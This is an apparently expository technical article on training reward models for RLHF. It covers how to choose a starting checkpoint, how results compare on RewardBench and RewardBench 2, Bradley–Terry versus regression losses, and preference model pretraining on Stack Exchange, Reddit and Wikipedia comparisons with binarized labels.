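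Preference data can supply this familiarity directly. Meta warns that a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly when the policy starts producing answers unlike those in the training data, so it collected comparisons in weekly batches and gathered new ones from the latest chat models before each round of tuning. As the chat models improved, labelers more often found the two answers nearly equal. The reward model was also least accurate on these pairs. On Meta's helpfulness test, its accuracy was 80.7 percent when labelers had called one answer "significantly better" and 54.7 percent when they saw a negligible difference or were unsure.

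Ziegler and colleagues tested whether it helps to keep collecting comparisons as the policy trains. In one condition, labelers judged only the original model's summaries. In the other, they also judged summaries from the policy during training. With 60,000 labels per condition, labelers preferred summaries from the policy in the second condition about two-thirds of the time. On the style tasks, the two conditions performed about equally. The reward models in both conditions started from the same checkpoint, so the difference on summaries came from the data. The team cautioned that training runs varied considerably and that repeating them with human labelers was expensive.

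Llama 2's two reward models, which started from the same kind of checkpoint, also show how much the training data can matter. On the clearest helpfulness pairs, the helpfulness model had an accuracy of 80.7 percent and the safety model 64.6 percent. Over all the helpfulness pairs, they scored 63.2 and 56.2 percent. GPT-4, which has broad knowledge but was not trained on the relevant preferences, scored 58.6 percent on the full set when Meta asked it to choose the better answer, closer to the safety model than to the helpfulness model.

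### Llama 3 and the choice of a common ancestor

Meta reportedly started Llama 3's reward model from the pretrained checkpoint, before any chat training. If so, Meta stopped using chat checkpoints as the starting point within a year. The argument about knowledge would still apply, because the base checkpoint and the chat models share the same pretraining.

By 2024, it was harder to say which policy a reward model should match. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta typically sampled between 10 and 30 answers for each prompt and used the reward model to select the best one. The answers usually came from the best chat model of the previous round, but sometimes from the checkpoint that was best at a particular skill. For programming, Meta trained a separate code expert. It branched this model from the main pretraining run, trained it on another trillion tokens, more than 85 percent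 of them code, and then put it through its own supervised and preference training.

A reward model that starts from one chat checkpoint shares that checkpoint's tendencies, but not necessarily the code expert's. The pretrained checkpoint has no such tendencies and is related to all of the chat models. But it lacks the code expert's extra training, so the knowledge gap could return on obscure programming questions. Meta could reduce this risk by checking code with other tools, as it did for much of its synthetic data.

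Meta also changed the comparisons. Llama 2's annotators had rated how strongly they preferred an answer, and Meta used the rating to subtract a margin m from the score difference in the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m )

A larger m requires a wider gap before the loss becomes small. The margin improved accuracy on clearly different pairs, but large margins reduced it on close ones. For Llama 3, Meta kept only pairs where annotators had rated the chosen answer "better" or "significantly better". The two reward models differed in training data as well as in their reported starting checkpoints, so comparing their accuracies wouldn't isolate the effect of the checkpoint.

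Malik and colleagues still called the older convention standard in 2025, after Llama 3 had departed from it. However, the pipelines described here are all more than two years old and may not reflect what the leading laboratories do now.

### Convenience, size and shared errors

The reasons for starting from the supervised policy are largely practical. The checkpoint already exists, and its tokenizer and chat format match those of the policy being trained. A reward model with a different tokenizer can still score a finished answer if the software decodes the answer to text and retokenizes it. But its weights are a poor starting point for PPO's value function, because the value function has to estimate future reward at each of the policy's tokens.

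Those advantages require a shared model family, but the checkpoints and sizes can differ. Ouyang and colleagues used one tokenizer for all their models, so a 6-billion-parameter value function could process the 175-billion-parameter policy's tokens directly. The smaller size also saved memory. PPO with a KL penalty uses four networks: the policy, a frozen copy of its starting point, the reward model and the value function. They would total 700 billion parameters if each had 175 billion, but they total 362 billion when the reward model and value function have 6 billion each.

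In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, by contrast, OpenAI kept the reward model, policy and value function at the same size. This limits the reward model's accuracy when the policy is small. OpenAI trained reward models from 160 million to 13 billion parameters and found that doubling the size raised validation accuracy by about 1.8 points, while doubling the number of comparisons raised it by about 1.1. At those rates, matching one doubling of model size would take roughly three times as many comparisons.

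The same trend predicts a gap of about 4.3 points between the 1.3- and 6.7-billion-parameter reward models. On news summaries, which neither had trained on, the smaller model agreed with labelers 62.4 percent of the time and the larger 66.5 percent, a gap of 4.1 points. A team with a small policy can still train a larger reward model by fine-tuning a larger model from the same family on the same demonstrations and starting from that. It is less certain that the added accuracy improves the policy, because the smaller reward models in InstructGPT's preliminary experiments led to equally strong policies.

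Errors that the reward model shares with the policy are harder to avoid. Suppose the supervised policy learned a false claim about a medicine from the demonstrations. The policy repeats the claim, and a reward model that started from the same weights has no stored fact that contradicts it. The KL penalty doesn't help either, because the answer was already likely under the supervised policy. The correction has to come from labelers who recognize the mistake or from a source outside the model family.

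Meta ran into a related problem when it generated programming examples for Llama 3. The smaller models improved when they were trained on a larger model's answers, but training the 405-billion-parameter model on its own answers didn't help and could make it worse. Meta then ran and tested the model's code and returned the error messages, which gave the model information it couldn't produce by itself. About 20 percent of the solutions were wrong at first and correct after revision. Test results don't depend on what the model has learned, unlike scores from a reward model that has learned the same falsehoods as the policy.

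Two graders with a common origin aren't interchangeable, though. Meta selected supervised training examples by scoring them with the reward model and also prompting a Llama 3 checkpoint to rate them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports "high disagreement rates" between the two, and Meta found the most good examples by accepting those that either grader rated highly. Some of the disagreement must come from the different cutoffs, since the reward model's was the top quarter of scores and the checkpoint's was a perfect rating. Still, the checkpoint found good examples that the reward model missed, so a second grader from the same family is a useful and easy addition for a team that has no outside check. But the two would probably agree about a false claim that the whole family learned in pretraining.

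## Choosing between base, instruction-tuned and preference-tuned checkpoints

The InstructGPT team compared three starting checkpoints but published no scores. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, and Malik and colleagues did publish scores. Within each study, the reward models shared preference data but started from different checkpoints, and the base checkpoint scored lowest. The two teams seem to disagree about which chat checkpoint is best, although they used different training methods and tests.

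### What the two benchmarks measure

RewardBench (2024) has 2,985 items, each with a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. A reward model gets an item right if it scores the better answer higher, so random guessing gets 50 percent. The items fall into four categories. Chat pairs a good answer with a bad one, and Chat Hard pairs a great answer with a good one. Safety pairs a refusal with an answer that complies with an unsafe request. Reasoning pairs correct and incorrect solutions to math and programming problems. The overall score is the average of the four accuracies.

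The preference labels for some Chat Hard items came from GPT-4. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2025) compared its best reward model with a rival whose training data included GPT-4's judgments. Its model came within 2.2 points of the rival on the three human-labeled subsets but trailed by 10.8 to 19.2 points on the three GPT-4-labeled ones. Some of the rival's lead probably reflected agreement with GPT-4 rather than better judgment.

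RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts. Outside the Ties domain, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25 percent. About 70 percent of the prompts come from people's conversations with chatbots and had not appeared in earlier benchmarks.

| Domain | Prompts | What separates right from wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | The wrong answers contain factual errors, some of them planted |
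| Precise instruction following | 160 | The right answer obeys a checkable rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Math | 183 | The right answer reaches the correct result |
| Safety | 450 | The right answer complies or refuses as a set of written rules requires |
| Focus | 495 | The wrong answers respond to a slightly different question |
| Ties | 102 | Several answers are right, and the reward model should treat them alike |

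One Ties prompt asks for a color of the rainbow and has seven right answers. A reward model earns credit for scoring all seven above every wrong answer, and for keeping the gap between right and wrong answers wider than the spread among the right ones. The overall score weights the six domains equally, so each Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as each Focus prompt.

Small differences in these scores mean little. A score of 62 percent on the 183 math items has a standard error of about 3.6 points. The overall score has a standard error of roughly 1.3 points, if the Ties score can be treated as an ordinary accuracy.

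The safety items also depend on a particular view of what a chatbot should do. One prompt in RewardBench 2 asks for a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun, and refusing counts as the correct answer. A checkpoint that has already learned to refuse such requests has an advantage on these items, even if the reward model's users don't want refusals.

Both benchmarks use answers that other models wrote in advance, and except in the Ties subset, they test only the order of the scores. Malik and colleagues scored 113 reward models on RewardBench 2 and also had each one pick the best of 16 answers to prompts from seven other benchmarks. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.87. RewardBench 2 predicted results from PPO much less well, particularly when the reward model and the policy came from different lineages.

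### Forty chat models and one small dataset

Ahrabian and colleagues use "base model" to mean any starting checkpoint. Their main comparison covers 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters, the newest from December 2024. At least half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench at the time started from Llama 3 models, so the team used Llama as the baseline.

They trained two kinds of reward model from each checkpoint. They trained the first with the Bradley–Terry loss for one epoch on HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset from Wang and colleagues with only 6,766 training pairs. The second was a regression model, which they trained for two epochs on HelpSteer2, using squared error as the loss, to predict annotators' ratings of answers on five attributes, including correctness and verbosity. The team then searched for the weights that best combined the five predictions into one score. They tried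 ten learning rates for each combination of checkpoint and method, and the experiments took about 4,500 GPU-hours.

The table compares the Llama model in each size group with the best alternative. Scores are overall RewardBench results.

| Size group | Method | Llama score | Best alternative | Its score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 billion | Bradley–Terry | 55.6 (Llama 3.2 1B) | Gemma 2 2B | 69.9 | 14.3 |
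| Under 3 billion | Regression | 67.8 (Llama 3.2 1B) | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 78.6 | 10.8 |
| 3 to 6 billion | Bradley–Terry | 56.9 (Llama 3.2 3B) | Qwen2.5 3B | 70.5 | 13.6 |
| 3 to 6 billion | Regression | 77.7 (Llama 3.2 3B) | Qwen2.5 3B | 80.8 | 3.1 |
| 6 billion and up | Bradley–Terry | 68.7 (Llama 3.1 8B) | Qwen2.5 7B | 76.1 | 7.4 |
| 6 billion and up | Regression | 83.2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | Gemma 2 9B | 88.1 | 4.9 |

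Ahrabian and colleagues describe the gains as 3 to 14 percent, which fits the differences in points. The largest gain is partly due to model size, because Gemma 2 2B has 2.6 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 1B has 1.2 billion. Qwen2.5 1.5B is closer in size to the Llama model, and with the Bradley–Terry loss it still scored 11.0 points higher.

Regression scored higher than Bradley–Terry for all but three of the 40 checkpoints, sometimes by a wide margin. Falcon3 10B, for example, scored 85.9 with regression and 57.7 with Bradley–Terry. The team saw more overfitting and instability with the Bradley–Terry loss. The regression models also had more supervision. HelpSteer2 has about 10,000 prompts with two answers each and five ratings per answer, or about 100,000 ratings, whereas the Bradley–Terry models were trained on 6,766 pairwise choices.

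### Five descendants of one base checkpoint

All 40 of those models are chat models. To see what chat training contributes, Ahrabian and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 8B Base with five of its descendants as starting points. Three come from successive stages of Tulu 3. The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the policy's answers, for example against the known solution to a math problem. A fourth descendant, Hermes 3, comes from another developer and went through supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

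The scores in this table all come from the regression method.

| Starting checkpoint | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Base | 93.9 | 53.7 | 64.7 | 79.1 | 72.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 95.3 | 70.8 | 84.9 | 85.8 | 84.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B DPO | 94.7 | 69.1 | 82.3 | 80.1 | 81.6 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final | 93.3 | 65.6 | 83.5 | 78.5 | 80.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 95.3 | 68.2 | 84.6 | 84.7 | 83.2 |
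| Hermes 3 8B | 95.5 | 71.3 | 83.8 | 74.0 | 81.1 |

Supervised fine-tuning raised the overall score by 11.3 points from the base checkpoint's 72.9, which is the 15.5 percent relative gain given in the paper. Safety rose by 20.2 points and Chat Hard by 17.1, together accounting for about four-fifths of the improvement. Chat barely changed because the base checkpoint already got 93.9 percent of those items right.

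The two later Tulu stages lowered the score by 2.6 and 1.4 points. The Reasoning score fell the most, and the final checkpoint scored slightly below the base checkpoint there. Ahrabian and colleagues found this surprising, since RLVR was meant to improve math. They point out that only 31 percent of the Reasoning items are about math and the rest are about code.

Malik and colleagues started from four of the same descendants and added a pair of Qwen checkpoints. They trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on about 350,000 preference pairs, 270,000 from the Tulu 3 preference mixture and 80,000 from the Skywork mixture, and tested on RewardBench 2. Each row shows the best run from that checkpoint.

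| Starting checkpoint | Factuality | Instructions | Math | Safety | Focus | Ties | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Base | 72.0 | 36.2 | 61.2 | 82.7 | 83.2 | 54.1 | 64.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 73.3 | 38.8 | 57.9 | 89.8 | 88.9 | 60.6 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B DPO | 75.2 | 38.8 | 62.8 | 86.0 | 85.5 | 64.0 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final | 76.4 | 40.0 | 61.7 | 86.4 | 84.8 | 62.8 | 68.7 |
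| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 74.3 | 44.4 | 61.7 | 89.6 | 90.7 | 76.4 | 72.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Base | 69.9 | 36.2 | 68.3 | 83.1 | 80.8 | 71.1 | 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 74.7 | 44.4 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 81.4 | 87.6 | 73.3 |

The base checkpoints again come last in their families, 7.9 points behind Instruct for Llama and 5.1 points behind for Qwen. But about half of each gap comes from Ties, a domain with only 102 prompts. Averaged over the other five domains, the gap is 5.1 points for Llama and 2.7 for Qwen. Chat training seems to have helped most with giving equally good answers similar scores, which best-of-N sampling hardly requires.

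Math scores depend more on the model family than on the training stage. Qwen's base checkpoint scored 68.3, well above any of the Llama descendants. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct scored 71.6, beating a reward model built on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which scored 69.9. A team that mainly grades math would gain more by switching model families than by moving from a base checkpoint to a chat model in the same family.

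Wang and colleagues made the same comparison with larger models. In early experiments, they found that Llama 3.1 70B Instruct was a better starting checkpoint than either Llama 3.1 70B Base or Nvidia's much larger Nemotron 4 340B. They give no scores for those experiments.

### Why the two rankings differ

Ahrabian and colleagues found that Tulu 3 SFT scored 1.0 point higher than Llama Instruct, while Malik and colleagues found that it scored 4.6 points lower. The training method can account for the change in order. Ahrabian and colleagues used regression for their stage comparison, but both teams rank Llama Instruct first when they use Bradley–Terry loss. In Ahrabian and colleagues' Bradley–Terry results for the chat models, Llama Instruct scored 68.7, Tulu 3 SFT 62.1, the final Tulu 3 model 58.8 and Tulu 3 DPO 58.6.

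That agreement is only moderate evidence, because the small Bradley–Terry runs were erratic. Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are close relatives, and their scores were within 1.1 points of each other with regression but 7.8 points apart with Bradley–Terry.

The teams also got different results when they compared the supervised and preference-tuned Tulu checkpoints as starting points. Ahrabian and colleagues got better results from the supervised checkpoint with both losses, while Malik and colleagues found that the better choice depended on the data mixture. The overall scores from Malik and colleagues for each mixture follow.

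| Starting checkpoint | Tulu mixture (270,000 pairs) | Skywork mixture (80,000) | Both (350,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B DPO | 62.0 | 66.0 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final | 62.5 | 65.2 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |

The supervised checkpoint scores 0.7 to 1.5 points higher than the two later Tulu checkpoints when trained on either mixture alone, but 0.5 points lower when trained on both mixtures. Training on the Tulu pairs a second time apparently gave the DPO checkpoint no advantage.

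Unequal tuning could explain part of the supervised checkpoint's lead. Malik and colleagues ran most of their initial hyperparameter searches on Tulu 3 SFT and report the best run from each checkpoint, which favors the checkpoint with the most runs. Two of their reward models had the same checkpoint, data, learning rate and number of epochs, yet scored 60.0 and 59.1. If repeated runs had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the best of ten runs would beat the best of two by about 0.7 points on average, even with equally good checkpoints.

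The learning rate and number of epochs matter more than any of these gaps. Starting from Tulu 3 SFT and using only the Tulu mixture, Malik and colleagues tried three learning rates for one, two and three epochs, and the scores ranged from 49.8 to 63.5. A second epoch raised the score from 60.0 to 63.5 at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, but lowered it from 55.6 to 52.9 at 2 × 10⁻⁵. Ahrabian and colleagues ran all their Bradley–Terry training for one epoch. They selected a learning rate for each checkpoint, but their validation set had only 352 pairs, which gives an accuracy of 70 percent a standard error of 2.4 points.

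Finally, the benchmarks test different skills. The drop in Reasoning contributed most to the later Tulu checkpoints' lower RewardBench scores, and most Reasoning items test code. RewardBench 2 has no code domain, so a loss of coding skill would lower a model's RewardBench score but might not change its RewardBench 2 score.

Preference tuning may therefore have made the Tulu checkpoints slightly worse starting points, particularly for judging code. This doesn't justify always choosing a supervised checkpoint, because Llama Instruct, which is also preference-tuned, gave better Bradley–Terry reward models than Tulu 3 SFT. Testing whether Llama's own supervised version was better still would require an intermediate checkpoint, which publishers rarely release.

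### Whether more preference pairs close the gap

As a reward model trains on more pairs, it should depend less on its starting checkpoint, and the base checkpoint's disadvantage should shrink.

The two sets of results are compatible with this. With the small dataset, moving from the base checkpoint to Tulu 3 SFT closed 42 percent of the gap to a perfect RewardBench score. With 350,000 pairs, the same move closed 9 percent of the gap on RewardBench 2. For Llama Instruct, the figures are 38 and 23 percent. But the loss and the benchmark also differed between the two sets, so any of the three changes could explain the smaller gains with more data.

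The safety scores suggest that the content of the pairs matters as well as their number. Wang and colleagues say that their dataset contains no unsafe content, so a base checkpoint could learn little from it about when to refuse. After training on the matching HelpSteer2 ratings, the base checkpoint was 20.2 points behind Tulu 3 SFT on safety. Malik and colleagues found the Skywork mixture especially useful for safety, and after they added it to the Tulu mixture, the base checkpoint was only 7.1 points behind. Qwen's base checkpoint did better on safety than Qwen Instruct. A team with a small dataset may be able to make up for much of a base checkpoint's weakness on safety by adding some pairs about refusals.

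The gap in precise instruction following was harder to close. After training on 350,000 pairs, the base checkpoints of both families still scored 8.2 points below their Instruct versions.

The gap between two chat checkpoints doesn't shrink steadily with more preference data either. Llama Instruct led Tulu 3 SFT by 3.8 points with the 80,000 Skywork pairs, 5.9 with the 270,000 Tulu pairs and 4.6 with both sets combined. Qwen Instruct was 2.2 points behind Tulu 3 SFT with the Skywork pairs and 5.1 points ahead with the combined data. A team that tested only with the Skywork pairs could easily have rejected Qwen Instruct, which scored highest of the three with the combined data.

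*WorldPM* (2025), which tests an extra training stage on public preferences, offers a cleaner comparison because it changes the fine-tuning data while keeping the benchmark the same. On a test of human preferences, the extra stage raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter reward model by 1.6 points when fine-tuning used HelpSteer2, and by about 0.6 points with each of two larger datasets.

A direct test would train reward models from a base checkpoint and from its chat version on increasingly large subsets of one dataset. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) varies the amount of data this way, but only for Qwen3 base checkpoints. It increases the number of comparisons from 600 (2 prompts) to 300,000 (1,000 prompts), with 300 for each prompt. A 70-billion-parameter reward model labels the comparisons. Without runs from chat checkpoints, the results can't show how quickly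 the advantage of a chat checkpoint disappears.

Differences between whole training recipes can be larger than the gap between base and chat checkpoints. Reward models trained from Qwen2.5 7B Instruct scored 76.1 on RewardBench in Ahrabian and colleagues' Bradley–Terry runs and 86.5 in their regression runs. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), Nvidia's paper on a family of reasoning models, a reward model trained from the same checkpoint scored 92.0.

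### Shortlisting candidates

Few teams can train reward models from 40 checkpoints, so Ahrabian and colleagues checked whether benchmark results could narrow the choice. They collected 33 benchmarks that developers already report for their chat models, covering subjects such as math, coding and common sense. Several correlated with the reward-model scores at 0.8 or higher. The best predictor was ANLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another, using examples chosen to fool language models.

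A high correlation can still produce a poor shortlist. The team measured how many of the top k checkpoints on a benchmark were also among the top k starting points for reward models. They call this share the coverage:

coverage at k = (number of checkpoints in both top-k lists) / k

They set aside any benchmark with a coverage below 0.4 at k = 5 or below 0.7 at k = 10, which left few. A coverage of 0.4 at k = 5 means that the list includes only two of the five best checkpoints. Five checkpoints picked at random from the 40 would include an average of 0.6 top-five checkpoints, so the benchmarks help, but not enough to identify the best one.

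Both results can be true because of how the scores are spread. The regression scores run from 53.9 to 88.1, and almost any benchmark can separate a weak half-billion-parameter model from a strong one with 9 billion. The top ten lie within about 7 points of each other, so ranking them in the wrong order hardly affects the correlation, but a team choosing among good candidates needs to know the right order.

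Combining benchmarks worked better than using a single one. Ahrabian and colleagues fitted an elastic net, a form of linear regression that sets the weights of less useful inputs to zero. The inputs that remained were two coding benchmarks (MBPP+ and HumanEval+), a test of toxic language (ToxiGen), a test of instruction following (IFEval) and the number of parameters. Coverage for the top five to ten models rose by an average of 18 percent over the best single benchmark, or roughly one more correct model in a list of five if these are percentage points. They fitted the final version to all 40 models and then used it to rank the same models, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

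They also estimated what data each model was pretrained on, using the probabilities it assigned to a million documents from sources such as GitHub, Wikipedia and Stack Exchange. Adding these estimates as inputs reduced the average prediction error from 3.2 to 1.7 percent. The same caution applies, since more inputs make it easier to fit a small group of models.

A larger problem is that the best starting checkpoints depend on the loss. Only two checkpoints, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, are in the top five for both regression and Bradley–Terry. A team that planned to use Bradley–Terry would therefore get a coverage of only 0.4, even from a complete set of regression results.

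A newer checkpoint can make a worse reward model. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that Qwen3 reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, consistently made worse Bradley–Terry reward models than Qwen2.5 Instruct models of the same size. The two generations also differ in pretraining, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training.

Size is a more dependable guide to reward-model performance within a family than across families. In the same experiments, reward models improved steadily from Qwen2.5 7B Instruct to the 72-billion-parameter version, which scored 95.2. Across families, a larger checkpoint may not produce a better reward model. In the RewardBench 2 experiments, the reward model from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.8 and the one from Tulu 3 70B SFT scored 72.2, though Malik and colleagues tried fewer settings at the larger size.

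Benchmarks can eliminate weak candidates, but the final choice requires training a trial reward model from each remaining one, using the intended loss and a sample that covers all the sources in the full dataset. Each candidate needs its own search over learning rates. With a dataset the size of HelpSteer2-Preference, one epoch takes about 106 updates at a batch size of 64, so the trials take little compute.

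### Starting from another reward model

A team can also start from a checkpoint already trained to score answers. Wang and colleagues tested this with two kinds of label for the same pairs of answers. Annotators rated each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4, and also said which answer in the pair was better and by how much, from 1 ("slightly better") to 3 ("much better").

They first trained a regression model from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to predict helpfulness alone. They then trained Bradley–Terry models on the preference pairs, starting either from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct or from the regression model. For each start they tried three versions of the loss. One was the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, and another subtracted a margin from the score difference, as Llama 2 did. The third, which they call scaled Bradley–Terry, multiplies the loss by the strength of the preference m:

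loss = −m log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

A "much better" pair then has the same effect as three copies of a "slightly better" pair. Unlike the margin version, this loss doesn't require a wider gap between the scores.

| Loss | From Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | From the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| With a margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

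Starting from the regression model raised the RewardBench score by 1.0 to 1.5 points, but that model had already scored 93.0 before training on preference pairs. Further training with the ordinary loss lowered its score slightly, the margin loss left it unchanged, and the scaled loss raised it by 0.7 points. That gain could be partly chance, because with 2,985 items and an accuracy near 93 percent, the standard error is about half a point even ignoring the unequal category sizes.

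Wang and colleagues suggest that the regression model is a better start because a chat model with a new score head has a high loss when training begins. If the regression model predicts a helpfulness of 3.2 for the chosen answer and 2.2 for the rejected one, the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on that pair starts at 0.31, compared with 0.69 for a model that can't tell the answers apart. Preference training can then focus on the many pairs where the ratings don't show which answer is better. Annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5 percent of the cases where both answers had the same helpfulness rating.

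The two-stage models also had more supervision, since they learned from both ratings and pairs, while the models that started from Llama Instruct learned only from pairs. The experiment therefore supports using both kinds of label, but it can't separate the benefit of a better starting point from the benefit of more supervision. Training one model on both kinds of label at once would help to separate them.

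The team got its best result, 94.1, by adding a step called ExPO, which needs no extra training. ExPO takes the change in weights between the regression model and the scaled Bradley–Terry model and extends it in the same direction. Wang and colleagues tried about 30 values for the size of this extension and chose a factor of 1.52. If they used RewardBench scores to choose it, some of the final 0.4-point gain would come from selecting a value that scored well by chance.

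## Adding a training stage on public ranked data

Wang and colleagues first trained their reward model on annotators' ratings, which are slow to collect. Public websites hold millions of comparisons that developers can use without paying labelers, because readers vote on answers and editors undo bad edits. In preference model pretraining (PMP), developers train the network on these comparisons after it has learned to predict text and before they tune it on pairs from their own labelers.

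Askell and colleagues proposed the stage in 2021 to get more out of preference datasets of only a few thousand pairs. Many teams now have far more data than that, so the stage is worth adding only if it still helps with larger datasets.

### From votes and edits to pairs

Askell and colleagues built their comparisons from three sources.

| Source | Training pairs | Better text | Worse text |
|---|---|---|---|
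| Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites | 5.8 million | An answer with a higher vote score | Another answer to the same question |
| Reddit | 1.1 million | A thread ending in the comment with more upvotes | The same thread ending in a different comment |
| Wikipedia | 1.4 million | A section after an editor reverted suspected vandalism | The same section before the revert |

For Stack Exchange, they scored each answer as log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker had accepted it. Answers with 5 to 10 upvotes all score 3, so two answers need a fairly large difference in votes to form a pair, unless one was accepted. For Reddit, they used communities that they thought had good discussions. They left out one where people judge each other's behavior because it overlapped with a moral-judgment test they planned to use later.

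The three sources together provide 8.3 million pairs, about 70 percent of them from Stack Exchange. Binarization then doubles the number of pairs. At up to 1,024 tokens per text, one pass through the doubled set covers at most 34 billion tokens, or 8.5 percent of the 400 billion used to pretrain the language models. The stage uses much less compute than pretraining, but it is much larger than ordinary preference tuning.

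### Binarization

*WorldPM* shows a typical Stack Exchange pair, two answers to the question of whether every continuous function from the rationals to the rationals extends to a continuous function on the reals. Answer A, with 16 upvotes, says no and gives a counterexample. Answer B, with 6 upvotes, says yes, under a stated condition.

An ordinary ranked pair trains the network to score A above B. Askell and colleagues replaced it with two pairs, each of which contains the same answer twice under different labels:

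- GOOD:A over BAD:A
- BAD:B over GOOD:B

The network now has to decide whether a label suits a text. For any text x, let g(x) be the score of GOOD:x minus the score of BAD:x. The two versions of the loss are

ranked: −log σ( r(A) − r(B) )

binarized: −log σ( g(A) ) − log σ( −g(B) )

The binarized version is the standard loss for sorting texts into two classes. It is lowest when g(x) equals the log odds that a text like x won its comparison. If answers of a certain kind win 80 percent of the time, the best value of g for them is log 4, or about 1.39. The loss doesn't compare A with B directly, so it doesn't determine how the two answers should rank when the labels are absent.

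Binarization discards some information. B is labeled BAD because it lost to A, even though six readers liked it and it would have been labeled GOOD against a weaker text. Binarization also doesn't remove every shortcut, since a network can still learn that GOOD texts are usually longer.

Binarized pretraining gave higher accuracy than ranked pretraining, by about 5 percentage points on average after tuning on 500 pairs from the target task and about 2 points after 5,000 pairs. The results varied considerably between tasks.

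### The unscrambling hypothesis

The result surprised some members of the team. The team's explanation is that ranked pretraining teaches the network a fixed order of texts, which it may have to "unscramble" during tuning. Suppose that Stack Exchange readers favor long answers with several alternatives, while the labelers for a summarization task favor short summaries. A network that already ranks long texts first needs some of its tuning pairs to reverse that ranking. Binarized training leaves a looser order, so the network needs fewer pairs to correct it.

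Askell and colleagues tested the idea on 676 meaningless two-letter symbols, with a random order as the target ranking. They made four scrambled copies of the ranking by swapping randomly chosen symbols 10, 40, 160 or 640 times, pretrained a model on each copy, and tuned it on the target ranking. They pretrained a fifth model on binary labels, with GOOD for symbols in the top half of the target ranking and BAD for the rest.

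With more scrambling, the model needed more tuning pairs, and beyond a certain point pretraining was worse than none. The binary model learned about as efficiently as the one with 40 swaps.

The estimates in the table show why this result supports the hypothesis. They give the number of symbols each set of swaps moves and the share of all possible pairs that remain in the right order.

| Pretraining data | Symbols moved | Pairs in the right order |
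|---|---|---|
| 10 swaps | 3% | 98% |
| 40 swaps | 11% | 93% |
| 160 swaps | 38% | 77% |
| 640 swaps | 85% | 55% |
| Binary labels | None | 75% at best |

Binary labels can order two symbols only if they come from different halves of the ranking. About half of all pairs do, so with guessing on the rest, about 75 percent of pairs are ordered correctly. The binary model therefore started with much less information than the 40-swap model but needed about the same amount of tuning, so adding missing information seems easier than correcting wrong information.

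However, the experiment binarized only the target ranking, so its binary labels were coarse but always correct. Stack Exchange votes may rank answers differently from the labelers, and binarizing the votes carries those differences over. A closer test would also binarize the scrambled rankings and check whether they then do less harm.

### Gains by number of tuning pairs and model size

For the main experiments, Askell and colleagues pretrained seven models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, then tuned each one with and without PMP. They tested the resulting models on the summary comparisons from *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, on HellaSwag (where a model picks the most sensible continuation of an event) and on five sets of moral judgments.

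With 500 tuning pairs, PMP clearly improved average accuracy for models above roughly 1 billion parameters but didn't appear to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still benefited, but less. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the improvement was most noticeable below about 10,000 pairs, but final accuracy was often higher too.

The forum data had little in common with most of these tasks, but each of the three sources helped by itself. Models may also learn much the same thing from each source. Combining two summary-scoring models, one pretrained on Reddit and the other on Stack Exchange, raised accuracy by only about half a point, and combining models usually helps more when their mistakes differ.

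This evidence supports PMP for a team with a large model and few labels. It is much weaker evidence for a team with hundreds of thousands of pairs, and the moral-judgment tasks are very different from comparing two chatbot answers.

### The text loss and the end token

Training on the comparisons alone wasn't enough. Askell and colleagues added a text loss, which trains the network to reproduce the better text in each pair, to the usual preference loss:

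total loss = λ × (preference loss) + μ × (text loss)

They compared four versions of the extra stage, keeping both losses in the tuning that followed.

| Extra stage | λ | μ | Result after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | Baseline |
| Text loss only | 0 | 1 | About the same as the baseline |
| Preference loss only | 1 | 0 | Better with few tuning pairs, worse than the baseline with more |
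| Both | 1 | 1 | Better throughout |

Text loss alone changed little, which isn't surprising because it is just more language-model training. The team suspects that with preference loss alone, the network learns trivial features, such as the length of a text or how often certain tokens appear, and that training it to predict the text as well keeps it using the content. In a binarized pair, the better text may be BAD:B. Taken literally, the text loss then trains the network to write weak answers after BAD and strong ones after GOOD, which also requires it to represent the difference between them.

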